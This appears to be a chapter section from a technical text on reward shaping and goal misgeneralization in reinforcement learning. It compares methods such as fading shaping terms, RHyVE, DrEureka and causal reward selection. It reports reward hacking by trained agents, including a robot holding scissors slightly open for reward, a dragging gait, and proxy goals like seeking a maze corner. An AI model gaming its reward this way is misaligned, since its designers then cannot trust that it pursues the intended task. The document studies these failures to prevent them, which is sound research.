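*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists moving from dense to sparse rewards as one of three standard kinds of curriculum. *Planner-R1* (2025) does this in stages for language models that plan trips. At first, a plan earns partial credit for each kind of constraint it satisfies, and by the end, only plans that pass every check earn a reward. In *CompetEvo* (2024), where simulated robots fight each other, the dense rewards usually fade to zero by either the midpoint or the end of training. In the second case, the robots never train on the sparse reward alone.

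Fading out a shaping term can correct a misspecified reward. In the open-door level worked out earlier, the detour has a higher return than the direct route when the key bonus is 0.2, but a lower one once the bonus falls below about 0.05. With the linear schedule, the program therefore ranks the two routes correctly after about three quarters of the fade.

### Why the habit can remain

Removing the bonus doesn't necessarily remove the habit of fetching keys. If every training level has one key and a locked door, a policy that takes every key still earns the same return as one that takes only the keys it needs, so further training on the sparse reward doesn't favor either.

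If the habit wastes time during training, the sparse reward discourages it only weakly. Suppose an agent in the experiment proposed earlier fetches the useless ball in 99% of attempts, and skipping it would raise the return by 0.048. By the covariance formula used earlier, the pressure against fetching the ball is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.048, or about 0.0005. When the agent fetched the ball in only 10% of attempts and received a bonus of 0.2 for it, the pressure in favor was 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, nearly 40 times as large. An agent that never skips the ball gets no signal that skipping is better. The last stage of training may therefore need to be long, and the agent has to keep trying alternatives.

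The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt or unmonitored changes to the reward can leave a policy optimized for an intermediate objective. It recommends measuring performance on the final task throughout. These measurements would reveal the ball habit, but not a habit of fetching keys that does not lower performance in the training levels.

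### Does finishing on success alone help?

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared reward schedules for language models of three sizes. The models learned to plan trips within a budget and other constraints, and were then tested on seven sets of factual questions not used in this training. Each cell gives the success rate on trips, followed by the average score on the questions.

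| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% / 11.5% | 12.2% / 30.7% | 19.7% / 41.9% |
| Partial credit throughout | 33.1% / 24.3% | 47.0% / 31.6% | 62.8% / 36.7% |
| Success only | 33.8% / 21.8% | 46.6% / 31.6% | 60.9% / 38.7% |
| Partial credit, then success only | 34.9% / 16.9% | 49.9% / 35.0% | 57.0% / 41.1% |

The staged reward gave the two smaller models their best results on trips and the largest model its worst. On the questions, it was the worst choice for the smallest model but better than the other two rewards for the larger ones. Many of the differences are small, and there is no consistent pattern. The questions also don't test whether a model still pursues partial credit where that no longer helps, only whether a skill carries over to another task.

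Another option is to make early training easier without adding shaping terms. In *LEACL* (2026), a language model splits a robot's task into a series of easier ones, and the robot gets a reward only for completing them. This approach outperformed an earlier dense-shaping method on four of five manipulation tasks, though the two methods may differ in other ways too.

A program can also learn the weight of each shaping term during training. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) found that this worked even when the supplied term was harmful. In a pole-balancing task with a helpful term, however, the learned weights stayed positive throughout, so the method doesn't necessarily phase out a useful term.

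### Switching when the agent is ready

A fixed schedule requires someone to choose the switching time. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, base that choice on how well the agent can already do the task. Their system, RHyVE, starts with a few candidate rewards and works like this:

```text
at several points during training:
    copy the agent once for each candidate reward
    train each copy briefly on its own reward
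    score all copies with the same measure of success

if one reward wins consistently: use it throughout
if an early winner gives way to a stable later one: switch
if the results are unclear: don't switch
```

The copies share a policy, a critic and a training history, so the comparison shows which reward is most useful to this agent at this point. Early comparisons were unreliable because a weak agent rarely reached the states where the rewards differed.

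The main test was a robot arm opening a cabinet. The table gives average success scores over eight runs. The dense reward came first, followed by one closer to the task.

| Training | Highest score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short dense stage, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense stage twice as long, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |
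| Short dense stage, then task reward plus a potential | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The second row adds as much training as RHyVE's comparisons use. This extra training explains much of the difference in the highest scores but none of the difference in the final ones. The potential in the last row came from the old critic's predictions. In theory it preserves the best policy, but it kept little of the gain.

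The table has no row for keeping the dense reward throughout, so it supports starting with shaping more than it supports removing shaping. The short comparisons provide some evidence for removal, because at later points the copies trained on a task-focused reward did better than those that continued with the dense one.

Results with rewards written by a language model were less consistent. The fixed short dense stage raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. When Wu, Zheng and colleagues chose the schedule on some runs and tested it on others, they reported 0.298 for this second set in one table and 0.125 in another, so it's unclear whether choosing a schedule helped for that set. Every method reached the top score in a ball-balancing task and failed in a cube-stacking task. The main experiments measure learning on the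 training task, not what the agents pursue after a shift.

### Varying the training conditions

A more direct way to prevent misgeneralization is to train in conditions where earning each shaping term sometimes doesn't help complete the task. For DoorKey, some levels could have open doors, and others could have several keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls such levels "distinguishing," and the CoinRun results suggest that even a few can help.

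Varying the levels works only if the reward is right in the new ones. The program with the milestone bonus favors the detour when the door is open, so adding open-door levels would teach the agent to fetch needless keys. With the bonus removed or rewritten as a potential, the same levels would discourage the detour. The designer therefore has to correct the program before or while varying the levels.

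### DrEureka and the real robot

Robotics researchers often vary a simulator's physics during training so that policies also work on real machines. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-stage method in which GPT-4 chooses these variations as well as writing the reward.

GPT-4 first writes rewards through a Eureka search, with an added safety instruction. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 m/s, the instruction's requirements were a level torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits.

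The system then changes one physical parameter at a time and records the range in which the first policy still works. Finally, GPT-4 uses these ranges to choose which parameters to vary and by how much. Given a friction range of 0 to 10, for example, it chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tile and grass. It wrote 16 such configurations. The researchers trained policies on each and tested all the policies on the real robot.

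The final reward for running multiplies its five terms together, so a robot can't get much reward from the posture terms alone. Each term is at most 1, and the speed term is exp(−error), which is 0.135 for a robot standing still. A robot that stood still and scored 1 on the other four terms would therefore receive 0.135 per step, compared with 1 for perfect running. If the program had added the terms, the same robot would receive 4.135 out of 5.

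To test the safety instruction, Ma and colleagues compared policies trained without varied physics:

| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| No | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot dragged its hip and three of its feet, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. A search that ranked the two reward programs by simulated speed would have kept the worse one. The dragging gait is a case of misspecification, because the reward didn't penalize it. The fall looks more like a lost skill than a misgeneralized goal, since the robot did nothing competently after the move from simulation to the real world.

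The next table compares ways of choosing the physics, tested on a real 5-meter track. All rows except the first two use DrEureka's reward.

| Configuration | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, with fixed physics | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Fixed physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
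| Human-written ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full ranges in which the first policy worked | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's choices without those ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

GPT-4's choices of ranges helped only when it was given the conditions in which the first policy still worked. Without that information, 15 of its 16 configurations led to jerky, dangerous movement, which the researchers scored as zero. Two methods that tuned the ranges through repeated tests on the real robot reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s when they started from the same ranges. They took about 10 and 20 hours, compared with three for DrEureka.

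The comparison with the human-written setup is uneven because that policy had trained to run at many speeds and DrEureka's only at 2 m/s. Using the best of the 16 also favors DrEureka, since Ma and colleagues could not identify it before the real tests. DrEureka's average was still higher than the human-written result, and its best policy also kept up on artificial grass, on a sidewalk and with socks on the robot's feet.

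On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best DrEureka policy turned it by 9.39 radians and the average one by 4.67, compared with 3.24 for the human-written setup. The average DrEureka policy dropped the cube after about 16 seconds, while the policy from the human-written setup held it for all 20.

In the most striking result, a four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball, a task with no human-written setup to copy. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, loosely tethered to a person, and for more than four minutes in one outdoor demonstration. The physics differed substantially from the simulation, which modeled the soft ball as rigid.

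DrEureka varies only physical conditions, such as friction, mass, motor strength and gravity, so the reward terms and the task still call for the same behavior. On tile, grass or sidewalk, the robot should still run with its torso at 0.34 m. A low doorway would make the height term conflict with the task, but neither the training nor the real tests included anything like that. The system also chooses physical ranges in which the first policy still works, which would tend to exclude conditions that expose a wrong goal. Success on the real robot shows that the skill is robust, but it reveals little about which terms the policy has learned to pursue.

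### Admitting only terms that cause success

A designer could also try to keep misleading terms out of the program. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two robot hands must open a pair of scissors. A language model wrote a reward term for the scissors being open, which correlated with success but didn't cause it. The agent held the scissors slightly open to collect the reward without finishing the task.

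To see how shaping terms affect success, the researchers change the terms' weights, train new policies and measure their success. In one sample of their data, raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.50, with the other weights fixed, increased the score from 0.19 to 0.42. A term can also help at one weight and interfere at another. Raising the weight on the object's position from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.42 to 0.46, but raising it further to 0.8 lowered the score to 0.38.

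The system combines many such results with recordings of individual simulation steps to estimate which quantities affect success. It lists these causes and effects, and the language model may use only terms that, according to the list, lead to success. After learning from 14 robot-hand tasks, the system wrote rewards for six new ones without feedback from training on them. Average success was 0.85, compared with 0.09 when a language model inferred the causal links from the task descriptions instead.

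Yang and colleagues also scored recordings of a person controlling a real robot. Rewards written with the list ranked successful runs above failed ones in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without it. They did not train or run a policy on the real robot, so this tests only the reward, not a learned goal.

The method partly addresses misspecification. It tests whether rewarding a term during training increases success under the training conditions. DoorKey's key bonus would pass easily because it helps agents learn to reach the goal. But the method doesn't test whether the agent would keep fetching keys once they were useless, so terms that later become unwanted goals could also pass.

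The list of causes also covers only the physical quantities in its training data. Building it took 4,200 training runs, or roughly 50 hours on eight high-end processors, but designers can reuse it for similar tasks.

### Correcting the goal with a language model's preferences

In the maze experiment described earlier, Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to correct a goal that an agent had already started to learn. After 50 million of 75 million steps, they paused training and showed 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the agent might be learning to seek the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

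To train the reward model, they collected 158 runs in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these, seeing each pair in both orders because it tended to prefer whichever run came second. Besides replacing the original reward with the learned one, the researchers tried mixing the two:

R′ = λ × learned reward + (1 − λ) × original reward

With the learned reward alone (λ = 1), the gain was largest when the region where the cheese could appear had size 4, on a scale of 1 to 10. With an equal mix of the learned and original rewards, there was no gain for regions smaller than 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory think the learned reward mildly penalized going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, and that the original reward outweighed this penalty in the mix.

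GPT-4 could judge maze runs without being good at solving mazes. It solved only 10% of them itself but could tell whether a given run reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for tasks that are easier to judge than to do. But the study covers one game, and each result apparently comes from a single agent per method and region size. People also helped identify the shift. GPT-4 suggested several possible weaknesses, from moving walls to decoy cheese, and the researchers chose to act on the cheese's location.

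Later work suggests that using such feedback may not avoid shaping. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) trained a reward model on a language model's preferences in a gridworld with a key, a door and a goal. This model rewarded taking the key and opening the door, although no one had written terms for these milestones, and the agent learned much faster than with the sparse reward. A judge who sees only levels with locked doors will probably prefer runs that take the key, so the comparisons also need to include levels where the key is useless.

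### Comparing the methods

| Method | Effect on misspecification | Effect on misgeneralization | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade the shaping terms | Removes their effect if the task reward is right | May weaken habits that waste time in training | Slow learning after the terms are gone |
| Switch rewards by competence | Depends on the final reward | Untested after a shift | Extra training to compare rewards |
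| Vary the levels | None by itself | Helps if the term and the task separate | Harder training, and someone must foresee the shift |
| Vary the physics | None by itself | Untested for learned goals | Many policies to train and test |
| Add a safety instruction | Can penalize unwanted ways of doing the task | Untested | Slightly lower speed in simulation |
| Select terms by their effect on success | Can exclude some misleading terms | Untested, and may admit useful proxies | Thousands of training runs in advance |
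| Learn from a language model's preferences | Can replace a faulty reward | Helped in one maze game | Many judgments, and someone must foresee the shift |

The most common drawback of these methods is slower learning. An agent that loses its bonuses before it can reach the goal has only the sparse reward to learn from, and agents trained that way rarely learned to solve the larger DoorKey. Varied conditions can slow training too. DrEureka warns GPT-4 in its prompt that more randomization makes the task harder to learn with the same amount of computation.

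Foreseeing the shift is harder. With a reward program, a designer can ask when each term would stop serving the task. For the key bonus, the designer would quickly think of doors that are already open and keys that aren't needed. This check wouldn't have helped with CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the right although the reward had no term for direction.
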